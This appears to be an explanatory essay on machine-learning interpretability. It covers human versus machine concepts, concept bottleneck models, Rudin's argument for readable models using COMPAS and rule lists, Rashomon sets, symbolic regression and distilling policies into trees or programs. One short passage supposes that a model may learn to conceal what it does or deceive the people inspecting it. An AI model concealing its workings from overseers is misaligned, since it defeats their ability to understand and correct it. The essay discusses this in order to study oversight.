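# Constraining AI models to human concepts or teaching people the models' concepts

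## Human concepts, machine concepts and two ways to bring them together

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer through a long calculation. An automatic training procedure adjusts the numbers that govern this calculation, called weights, until the answers are good. Engineers choose the task, the data and the procedure, but not the intermediate quantities that the trained network computes, which need not correspond to any idea a person has. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies these quantities, have responded to this mismatch in two ways. Some build models that must compute their answers using human-readable concepts, rules or small circuits (sets of connected parts that perform one identifiable task). Others accept whatever concepts training produces, try to identify them, and teach them to people.

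A program that names the species of a bird in a photograph may compute a number that goes up when the bird has black wings. A birdwatcher would recognise that feature and could check it against the picture. The program may also compute a number that goes up for some mixture of feather texture and contrast along the edge of the wing. This pattern separates two similar species rather well, but nobody has named it or, perhaps, noticed it. Someone who wants to understand the program could rebuild it to work without the unnamed pattern, study the pattern until they can see it too, or describe the program's answers as well as they can in familiar terms such as wings and beaks, leaving the pattern out.

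### What counts as a concept

Researchers use the word "concept" for anything from a visible feature to an abstract idea. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge. By this they mean information that is useful for some task and minimal, with nothing irrelevant in it. In their example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can identify beaks in birds. Researchers can test a candidate concept by passing it to another person or AI system and checking whether the recipient then does better at a task.

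The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes recognition instead. It defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge that one can identify across different contexts, as a reader can recognize the financial sense of "bank" in different sentences. It adds that a concept need not have a natural description in human terms.

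Combining the two gives a workable definition of a concept as a reusable unit of knowledge that helps with a task and can be passed on to another person or model. "Black wings" easily qualifies. The unnamed pattern qualifies if it recurs across photographs and a learner who has picked it up can use it on new ones, but a quirk of a single photograph does not. A concept doesn't need a name. A machine-only concept is one that a model uses but for which people have no word or idea yet. Because the recipient may be another model, a machine-only concept could meet the definition even if no person ever manages to learn it.

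### The picture of H and M

Much of this work is based on a picture of two overlapping circles, which Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, presented in a conference keynote summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). Schut and colleagues, including Kim, use H for the concepts and knowledge that people have and the capabilities these make possible, and M for the machine's equivalent.

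The overlap, written M∩H, contains what both represent, such as black wings, if the bird classifier does compute something of the kind. The human-only part, H−M, contains what the machine lacks, such as the song of a species, which a birdwatcher knows but a classifier trained only on photographs cannot learn. The machine-only part, M−H, contains the unnamed pattern. The standard example is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win. Schut and colleagues place whatever idea lay behind the move in M−H.

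The circles make the two sets of concepts look more sharply bounded than they are. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would, on careful inspection, differ between people and machines. A number that tracks black wings in most photographs might also rise for dark wings in shadow. Calling it "black wings" hides the difference, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a new label would at least remind researchers that a difference probably exists. The size of H also depends on whose knowledge it includes, since an expert has more concepts than a beginner.

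Concepts outside the overlap can also disrupt how the ones inside it relate to each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment. A flatworlder navigates the Earth with two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, and expects that moving closer to one always means moving away from the other. Then a traveller dives into the ocean and gets closer to both. The two concepts are sound, but they appear to contradict each other until the flatworlder acquires the missing concept of depth. So removing M−H does not guarantee that the remaining concepts will relate to each other as people expect.

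Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that the gap between human and machine concepts will close without anyone's help. On that view, the overlap has grown as language models, which are networks that produce text, have gone from barely writing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry and code, and larger models should close the rest of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues object that models still react sharply to changes that look meaningless to people, such as one stray word in a prompt. They add that machines that outperform people will tend to widen the gap, because people do not yet know how to do what those machines can do.

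The argument from superhuman performance seems the stronger of the two, since an odd reaction to a stray word may simply be an error. But superhuman performance does not prove that M−H contains anything teachable. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of it: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. The last two put something teachable into M−H, but people may have nothing to learn from a program that wins only because it examines more positions per second.

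### Constraint, teaching and explanation after the fact

Constraining a model limits it to concepts it shares with people. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts concepts that people have named, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this design for modern networks. It is meant to prevent patterns that people haven't named from influencing the answer.

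Barez and colleagues separate semantic constraints, where people fix the concepts in advance, from structural ones, such as forcing most of a network's connections to zero. Under a structural constraint, the training procedure still determines the features, and people hope to understand them because there are few parts to follow. "Inside the overlap" is then more an aspiration than a description, since a small circuit may compute something that nobody has a word for. Barez and colleagues reserve the term "interpretable by design" for structural constraints, while Parisini and colleagues also apply it to concept bottlenecks. In the wider sense, a model is interpretable by design if its makers built or trained it so that people can read specified parts of its own calculation.

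Teaching people the model's concepts enlarges H and leaves M unchanged. In the abstract for the 2022 ICLR keynote *Beyond interpretability*, Kim describes the ultimate goal as a language that would let people "learn from and be inspired by AI". Schut and colleagues pursued this aim in chess by teaching grandmasters concepts from the program AlphaZero, and Hewitt and colleagues propose new words for machine concepts. The approach is attractive because, as *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) points out, modern systems often equal or exceed human expertise, and restricting them to a fixed list of human concepts then gives up the chance to learn from them.

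Both strategies shrink M−H, the part of the model's working knowledge that people cannot follow. Constraining the model removes concepts from M−H, so the model loses whatever those concepts contributed to the task. Teaching people expands H, but only as far as people are able to learn.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a finished model's behaviour, produced by a separate method and usually for a black box. It changes neither circle. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. For the bird classifier, the explanation might be a map that highlights the wing, or a simple rule about wings and beaks that reproduces most of the answers. The classifier's weights stay the same. The user's beliefs about the classifier may become more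 or less accurate, but the user gains no new concepts, and the unnamed pattern still has no name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the weakness of such accounts to ordinary training, which optimises for prediction and does not create a set of explanatory variables tied to the prediction.

Post-hoc methods overlap with the two strategies. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes the question of how a model works from the question of what else a user can learn from it, but concedes that the division is not absolute. Teaching in particular has to begin with post-hoc tools, because someone must first find the concept inside a finished model. It differs from post-hoc methods in that a person should end up having learned the concept and being able to use it.

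### Activations, logits, probes and bits

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using the weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. An *activation* is one of these numbers. Activations change with each input, while the weights are fixed after training. A *hidden state* is the whole list of activations at a layer. A language model has a separate hidden state at every layer for each word, or piece of a word, in the text.

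A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A *concept vector* is a direction in that space that stands for a concept. To measure how strongly the concept is present, researchers multiply the hidden state and the concept vector entry by entry and add up the products. With a hidden state of (2, 0, 1) and a concept vector of (0.5, 3, 1), the result is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. This method assumes that concepts correspond to directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, cite the wide range of concepts that researchers have extracted by relying on it, and accept that they may overlook concepts that a network represents in some other way.

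A language model starts its calculation by turning each word into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Training sets these numbers along with the rest of the model's weights. Columbia University's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes how researchers can also freeze a finished model and train only the embedding of a single new word.

The calculation ends with a *logit*, a raw score for a possible answer, which can be any number, positive or negative. For a yes-or-no question, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 2 gives about 88%, and a logit of −2 gives about 12%. With several possible answers, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Three species with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

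The *training loss* measures how bad the model's predictions are on the training examples, and training lowers it through small changes to the weights. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. In base 2, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives a loss of 1, and one quarter gives a loss of 2. To train for more than right answers, a designer can add terms to the loss, such as a penalty for misjudging wing colour.

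A *linear probe* tests whether a trained model's activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether the bird in a photograph has black wings. Researchers collect the model's hidden states for many photographs and fit a simple classifier to predict the answer from them. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, which gives a logit. If it predicts well on photographs left out of the fitting, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may still not use that information. To find out whether it does, Barez and colleagues explain, researchers have to change the activations along the direction the probe found and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

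*Mutual information* measures how much the knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and its unit is the bit. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin out of sight. The uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. A reliable friend who calls out the result removes all of it, so the call and the toss share 1 bit of mutual information. A friend who calls heads or tails at random removes none, and the figure is 0. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits, lower than 90% accuracy might suggest, because the listener never knows which calls are the wrong ones. The general formula is

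I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂[ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and p stands for probability. For the reliable friend only two pairs ever occur, each with probability ½, and each contributes ½ · log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½. A label with two possible values, such as "black wings" or "no black wings", can carry at most 1 bit about the species or about anything else. A model's score for black wings can take thousands of values, and so it has room for more.

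### Questions to ask of each method

The *capability cost* of a method for making models readable is the reduction in accuracy, increase in loss or extra computation that comes with using it. For example, the bird classifier may confuse the two similar species without its unnamed pattern. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is necessary, and Rudin calls its supposed necessity a myth. Teaching people the model's concepts takes nothing away from the model, but people may have to spend hours on a concept that turns out to be useless or unlearnable.

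*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A rule about black wings could reproduce the answers of a classifier that relies on beaks, because the two go together in the photographs. For constrained models, the question is whether the number labelled "black wings" represents black wings and nothing else. For teaching, it is whether the pupil learned the model's concept or a similar one.

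A method that sacrifices little and explains a model faithfully may still not improve anyone's understanding. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanation methods, distinguishes what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand, and calls for a separate evaluation of the benefit to users. The direct test is to give people problems before they study the model and new problems afterward. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) value human understanding for its own sake, whereas most earlier work treated explanations as a means to something else, such as finding faults.

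Either approach may have to work under adversarial conditions. A person may design inputs to mislead the model, the model may have learned to conceal what it does, or the training procedure may lower the loss in a way that works against the method. Kim and colleagues want models to act as teachers that keep track of what their users know, but they admit that this relies on the model's cooperation. If the model is deceptive, they think direct inspection of its internals may be the better tool. Constraining a model to human concepts doesn't require its cooperation, but the named concepts must be the only route from the input to the answer, and training will favour any other route that lowers the loss.

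## The argument for interpretable models instead of explained black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2018 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models they can read instead. Rudin's case rests on four claims:

- An explanation simpler than the black box must misdescribe it somewhere.
- The people who rely on the explanation cannot tell where.
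- In bail, parole, lending or medicine, such mistakes do serious harm.
- An interpretable model of about the same accuracy usually exists, so nobody has to run this risk.

The last claim, that accuracy and interpretability do not generally trade off, is independent of the others. Someone could agree that explanations mislead and still prefer an explained black box because it catches more tumours. Even a person who finds explanations adequate could choose the interpretable model because it is no less accurate.

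### Why a simpler explanation goes wrong

Rudin mainly criticizes post-hoc explanations that imitate the black box. An explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it, so any explanation people use alongside a black box must differ from it somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

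This conclusion is a little hasty. A user who has both the black box and the explanation model can run them on the same case and compare their answers, but differences in their reasons are much harder to find. In Rudin's example, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history alone. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a rule that predicts arrest "because they are black" could match most of the model's answers even though the model does not use race, and comparing answers would not expose the error.

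The argument also has less force against explanations that do not imitate the whole model. A lender might tell an applicant that $5,000 less debt would have secured the loan, and anyone with access to the model can check that by running it again. Rudin objects instead that many such statements are true at once, and the lender does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant. Maps that highlight the important parts of a photograph may correctly show which parts the network uses, but they do not show how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

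### COMPAS and a list of three rules

COMPAS is a proprietary score from 1 to 10 that courts in the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica collected the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and fitted a linear model to them. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS rated black defendants as riskier even after allowing for age and criminal history.

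Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica made a wrong assumption about age. They plotted the raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. In the equation in the vendor's guide, the score changes with age at a constant rate, so these lowest points should form a straight line, but they formed a curve. After subtracting this curve, Rudin, Wang and Coker found that COMPAS need not depend on race except through age and criminal history, though they cannot confirm this because the formula is secret. They report in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the vendor later called its equation an informal description. If they are right, ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS misled readers about the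 reasons behind the scores in the way Rudin warns about.

Could a readable model have done the job? Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, took ProPublica's file of 7,214 people and kept the 6,907 with complete records. Their algorithm, CORELS, then searched for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

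They set λ to 0.005, so each extra rule had to reduce the training error by at least half a percentage point. Checking every list of up to ten rules would take about 21 million years by their estimate. CORELS avoids this by discarding whole families of lists once it can prove that no list with a given beginning will beat the best one found so far. It finishes in about a minute, with a proof that no better list exists. In seven of ten runs, each on a different nine-tenths of the data, it arrived at these rules, sometimes in another order:

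1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

When tested on the tenth of the data held out from each run, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting scores of 5 and above as predictions of a new charge. This difference is not meaningful, because the results varied by almost two percentage points from run to run. Logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and several other standard methods did no better.

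The comparison with those other methods, such as random forests, matters more to Rudin's general claim than the comparison with COMPAS. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the vendor published it. Matching COMPAS therefore shows that courts don't need to buy a secret formula. The evidence that a more complex model doesn't predict better on these data comes from matching random forests.

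But these data may not allow any model to predict reoffending well. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders it should have dropped. People who received their score less than two years before the data collection ended stayed in the file only if they had reoffended. Correcting this lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, while the accuracy of COMPAS hardly changes. In the corrected file, predicting "no new charge" for everyone would be right about 64% of the time. COMPAS barely improves on that, and the rule lists, which CORELS learned from the uncorrected file, may not either. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that data sets of this kind can contain many other measurement biases and errors. The similar accuracy of COMPAS and the rule lists is therefore poor evidence that simple models can match complicated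 ones where good prediction is possible.

The vendor's objections vary in quality. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant was answering a different study, which had matched COMPAS with only two features. The company suspected that the researchers had built and tested their model on the same data. That objection does not apply to the rule lists, although nobody tested those outside Broward County either. The company also protested that the risk score has six inputs, not the 137 that critics often cite, because most of the questionnaire assesses defendants' needs. This weakens Rudin's supporting argument that if clerks mistype 1% of more than 130 answers, most questionnaires (about 73%) will contain an error. By Rudin, Wang and Coker's own count, the score for violent crime uses at most 26 of the answers, so at the same error rate no more than about 23% of questionnaires would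 contain an error in the answers it uses.

Rudin and colleagues value the rule list because people can criticise it, though they do not recommend that courts use it. Anyone who reads the first rule can see that it flags an 18-year-old man with no criminal record, and can object.

### Why a simple accurate model often exists

Rudin's more general reason for expecting accurate readable models is the *Rashomon effect*, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four people describe the same crime in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as all the models in a class whose loss is within a tolerance θ of the best:

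R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

Here F is the class of models (for example, all decision trees up to a certain depth), L is the loss on the training data, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the loss is the error rate and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of F that belongs to the set.

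Readable models predicted loan defaults about as well as black boxes on a data set that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition to build a black box and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eight-layer neural network predicted 72.2% of the outcomes correctly and boosted trees, a large weighted sum of decision trees, 72.3%. A readable model that adds up separate risk scores reached 73.8%, and a single tree with seven end points about 72%. These models relied on different information. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18%, but that of the additive model by only 1%. This also supports Rudin's worry about explanations, since a model that imitates a black box's answers may get them from different variables.

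Semenova, Rudin and Parr explain why a large Rashomon set should contain a simple model, starting with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of all the models in the class. In this case, a larger Rashomon set is more likely to include a simple model. If one model in a hundred is accurate and there are 500 simple ones, the chance that none of the simple ones is accurate is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If only one model in a thousand is accurate, the chance rises to about 61%.

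A more realistic version of the argument uses distance, because real simple models are not a random sample. It assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, meaning that the two give similar predictions. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it, because each ball has a complicated model at its centre and therefore a simple model somewhere inside. If four balls fit, at least four simple models are nearly as accurate as the best model. Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for tables of data, where shallow trees can approximate deeper ones. Without it, even a large Rashomon set may contain no simple models, because they could all be far away.

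Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why Rashomon sets are so often large. Their answer is noise in the outcomes. Whether someone reoffends may depend on whether they happen to find a job, which no court file records in advance. The explanation has four steps:

1. Noise makes the loss more variable. A model with an error rate of e has a loss variance of e(1 − e). If chance flips 20% of the labels, a model that was wrong 10% of the time is now wrong 26% of the time, and the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
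2. With a more variable loss, performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new data.
3. Analysts notice this when they test their models on held-out data, and they switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best. Semenova and colleagues found this on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

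More directly, random label flips also shrink the difference between any two models' error rates. At 20% noise, models with error rates of 10% and 14% move to 26% and 28.4%, so a gap of 4 points becomes one of 2.4. With a tolerance of 3 points, the weaker model enters the Rashomon set without having improved, because the noise hides part of the other model's advantage.

### From tables to images and language

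Recent comparisons on tables of data mostly support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty data sets and found no strict trade-off. But *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on a vast number of artificial tables, which clearly outperformed earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. This result weakens the claim that the choice of algorithm hardly matters for tables, although an average over many data sets doesn't show that TabPFN would beat a short rule list at predicting something as noisy as reoffending.

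Rudin also objects to comparing models on fixed data sets. While predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models helped the team and the power engineers find faults in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm. This is one team's experience rather than a controlled comparison, but benchmarks with fixed data cannot measure such a benefit. Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would show in each case whether the black box is more accurate.

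Rudin now accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for images and text. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin separates noisy problems, where the same input can lead to different outcomes, from problems with a definite answer, such as whether a photograph shows a chair. Rudin puts computer vision and language in the second group and says that extremely complex networks dominate both.

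Whether small readable models can match large networks probably depends more on the assumption about distance than on noise alone. Language models learn by predicting the next word, which is a noisy problem by Rudin's definition because the same opening can continue in many ways. Yet large networks are far better at it than small readable models. In a table, a column such as "prior offences" already means something, and a model can predict fairly well from a few such columns. With images, no short list of rules about individual pixels comes close to a good bird classifier.

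In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) make the bolder claim that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, even for deep neural networks. For images, Rudin's example is a network with an added layer of prototypes, which are parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble the prototypes and adds up the similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the original networks without the added layer.

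The final sum is easy to read and is part of the model's own calculation, but the layers below it, which learn how to measure similarity, are as hard to follow as before. Two heads may count as similar because of their shape, or because of the unnamed mixture of texture and contrast from the earlier bird example. Rudin expects that a transparent model can often find the same hidden patterns as a black box. This is plausible for a table, since the pattern has to be built from named columns, but for a photograph, somebody would first have to find a readable description of the pattern. For text, researchers have begun to test how much performance is lost to such readability by training language models that predict through named concepts.

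### Whether people can use a model they can read

Zachary Lipton objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that no type of model is readable in itself. A linear model with thousands of terms, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Rudin largely agrees and would call such large models black boxes too. CORELS penalizes the number of rules to keep its lists short.

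Rudin also argues that even when a model must be large, its individual decisions can be easy to explain. A lender's model might consist of hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. An applicant who meets one of them needs to see only that condition, which is a complete and accurate reason for the refusal. However, this does not help a regulator who wants to know how the model treats everybody else.

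Even a short model may not help the people who use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. All versions gave practically the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

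People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

This result counts against Rudin's argument that a judge who can see how a score works will adjust it better for facts it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime, which COMPAS does not consider. Participants had to make the same kind of adjustment for the unusual apartments, and transparency made them worse at it. But they were members of the public who were new to the model, whereas the engineers in New York worked with theirs over a long period and used it to find errors in the data. Judges might resemble either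 group, depending on how much time and training they get.

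## Models written as formulas and programs

The rule lists that CORELS found for reoffending are *symbolic* models. A person can write the whole model on paper in symbols with fixed meanings, such as "age" or "more than", and work out its answer by hand. Formulas, decision trees and computer programs are symbolic too, and they can express much more than four rules. Good ones are hard to find because they can't be learned the way a network learns, through many tiny changes to its weights. No tiny change turns a plus sign into a division sign, for example. Researchers therefore search through candidate formulas, translate a trained network into symbols, or have a language model write a program.

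### Searching for a formula

*Symbolic regression* looks for a formula that fits a table of data. It treats each candidate as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The formula 1.4·x + sin(y) has six such nodes: the plus sign, the multiplication sign, 1.4, x, the sine and y. PySR, a widely used program for symbolic regression, works roughly like this, according to *DeepPySR* (2026) and *CP-Analyses with Symbolic Regression* (2025):

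1. It creates several separate populations of candidate formulas.
2. It gives each formula f a cost, L(f) + β·c(f), where L is the error on the data, c is the number of nodes and β is the penalty per node.
3. It randomly changes formulas with low costs, for example by swapping an operation, and tunes their constants. From time to time it copies the best formulas from one population to another.
4. It keeps a record of the best formula at each length.

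Suppose someone drops a ball and measures how far it has fallen after t seconds. The search returns three formulas:

| Distance fallen | Nodes | Average error | Cost at β = 0.01 | Cost at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a·t | 3 | 1.90 m | 1.93 | 1.903 |
| a·t·t | 5 | 0.10 m | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| a·t·t − b·t·t·t | 13 | 0.08 m | 0.21 | 0.093 |

The longest formula's error is 0.02 lower than the middle formula's, but at β = 0.01 its eight extra nodes add a penalty of 0.08, so the middle formula has the best score. At β = 0.001 the extra nodes add only 0.008, so the longest formula has the best score.

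The right penalty is hard to know in advance, so PySR returns the whole *Pareto frontier*, which *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) defines as the formulas for which no other formula is both shorter and more accurate. All three formulas above are on the frontier. A nine-node formula with an error of 0.12 m would not be, because a·t·t is shorter and more accurate.

Someone still has to choose one formula from the frontier. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, chose the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. In the example, the step to a·t·t scores ln(1.90/0.10)/2, or about 1.47, and the step to the longest formula scores about 0.03. *A data-driven approach for star formation parameterization using symbolic regression* (2025) warns that such a rule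 tends to keep the main effect and lose finer ones, while taking the most accurate formula risks fitting noise. The extra term for the ball might reflect noise or air resistance. The data alone may not settle which, and a physicist would use what they know about falling objects.

### From a trained network to a formula

The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, so direct search soon becomes impractical. To avoid this, Cranmer and colleagues first trained a network and then searched for formulas that reproduce its parts. If a problem consists of two unknown functions with a billion candidates each, a joint search has to cover 10¹⁸ combinations. Once a network has learned the two functions separately, each can be searched on its own, for a total of two billion candidates.

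Their network predicted how simulated particles accelerate. For every pair of particles, one part of the network computed a list of numbers, called a message. The network added up the messages arriving at each particle, and another part turned the sum into an acceleration. This resembles Newtonian physics, where forces add up and acceleration is the total force divided by mass, but nothing required the messages to be forces.

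When each message contained 100 numbers, the true force components explained less than 4% of the variation in the main ones. When the researchers allowed only as many numbers per message as the simulation had spatial dimensions (two or three), this rose to 95–100% in all eight systems they report. A penalty on large messages worked about as well in six systems but failed in the two with electric charges. *SymTorch* (2026) later recovered the correct force laws, including one for charges, by gradually pruning the messages, without specifying the number of dimensions in advance.

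Cranmer and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the largest message number. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions it returned

(0.021·Δx − 0.077·Δy)·m₂ / r³,

where Δx and Δy are the distances between two particles along two axes, r is the total distance and m₂ is a mass. The form is right, but this is the force along a slanted direction that the network happened to settle on. A physicist who expects an inverse-square law will recognise it. Somebody who didn't know the law would have more trouble.

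The researchers also tried a problem whose answer nobody knew. In a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, the network learned to predict the excess density at each clump from the properties of the clump and its neighbours. The formula extracted from the network had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. To test how replacing the network with a formula affected accuracy, they repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the clumps. The formula's error was higher than the network's on the remaining clumps (0.081 against 0.063) but much lower on the excluded ones (0.089 against 0.142). This is a single data set, so it cannot show how often a formula will predict unfamiliar data better than the network it came from.

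A distilled formula can also teach people something. When Cranmer and colleagues withheld the masses, they obtained a formula that uses the relative speeds of neighbouring clumps and does about as well (0.120) as the hand-made formula with masses. They attribute this to heavier clumps pulling their neighbours in faster, which lets speed stand in for mass. An astronomer can understand this idea and use it elsewhere, so a concept that only the machine had becomes one that people share. Symbolic methods therefore serve both strategies, because people can run the formula in place of the network or learn from it. However, Cranmer and colleagues found other parts of the new formulas less clear and left them for later study.

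### Decision trees copied from game players

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as where to move the paddle in the video game Pong. *Reinforcement learning* trains a network to do this by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, turned such networks into decision trees with an algorithm called VIPER:

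1. The network plays, and VIPER records each situation and the action chosen.
2. VIPER fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided, and VIPER adds these to the records along with the action the network would take in them.
4. VIPER fits a new tree, repeats the process and returns the best tree.

The fitting gives more weight to situations where a mistake would lose more reward. The weight is the total reward expected if the network continues playing, minus the reward expected after the worst possible action. It is close to zero while the ball is far from the paddle, and large when the next move decides the point.

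Trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes matched the networks' perfect scores in Pong, in a simplified version of Pong, and in balancing a pole on a cart. Their structure also made them easy to check automatically. For the simplified game, the check found a situation in which the tree would miss the ball, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

Simpler policies lose more performance on harder tasks. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) copied expert networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks. The copies nearly always matched the experts on classic control problems such as pole balancing, but on average they did worse than the experts on simulated robots and Atari games. None of them solved Seaquest, a game with 180 numbers describing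 each situation. The trees had at most 128 nodes, and larger ones might have done better but would have been harder to read.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write a policy directly. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote Python programs to play Atari games and revised them after seeing how they played. One early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The revised program moved it towards the height the ball would reach five steps later, and the score rose from −8 to +18. A neural network trained for 20 million steps scored higher on Pong and two other games, but the programs did better on the remaining three with far less practice.

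*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-6 Astra. Codex received the source code of 16 simulated tasks, which included battles in the game StarCraft II, coordination exercises, small mazes, and controlling machines that land or walk. It wrote, tested and revised a program for each task, using at most 1,600 practice episodes per task and training no neural networks. The finished programs ran without the language model and received only the observations available to the neural networks they were compared with. Those networks trained for about 2 million steps on StarCraft and 10 million on the other tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran every method three times and also had Codex write programs without access to the source code.

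| Task | Standard network | Program, no source code | Program, with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 9 (wins) | 94.8% | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| StarCraft, corridor (wins) | 0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Maze with a locked door (successes) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Moon landing without wind (points) | 228 | 291 | 290 |
| Two-legged walking (points) | 209 | 236 | 296 |

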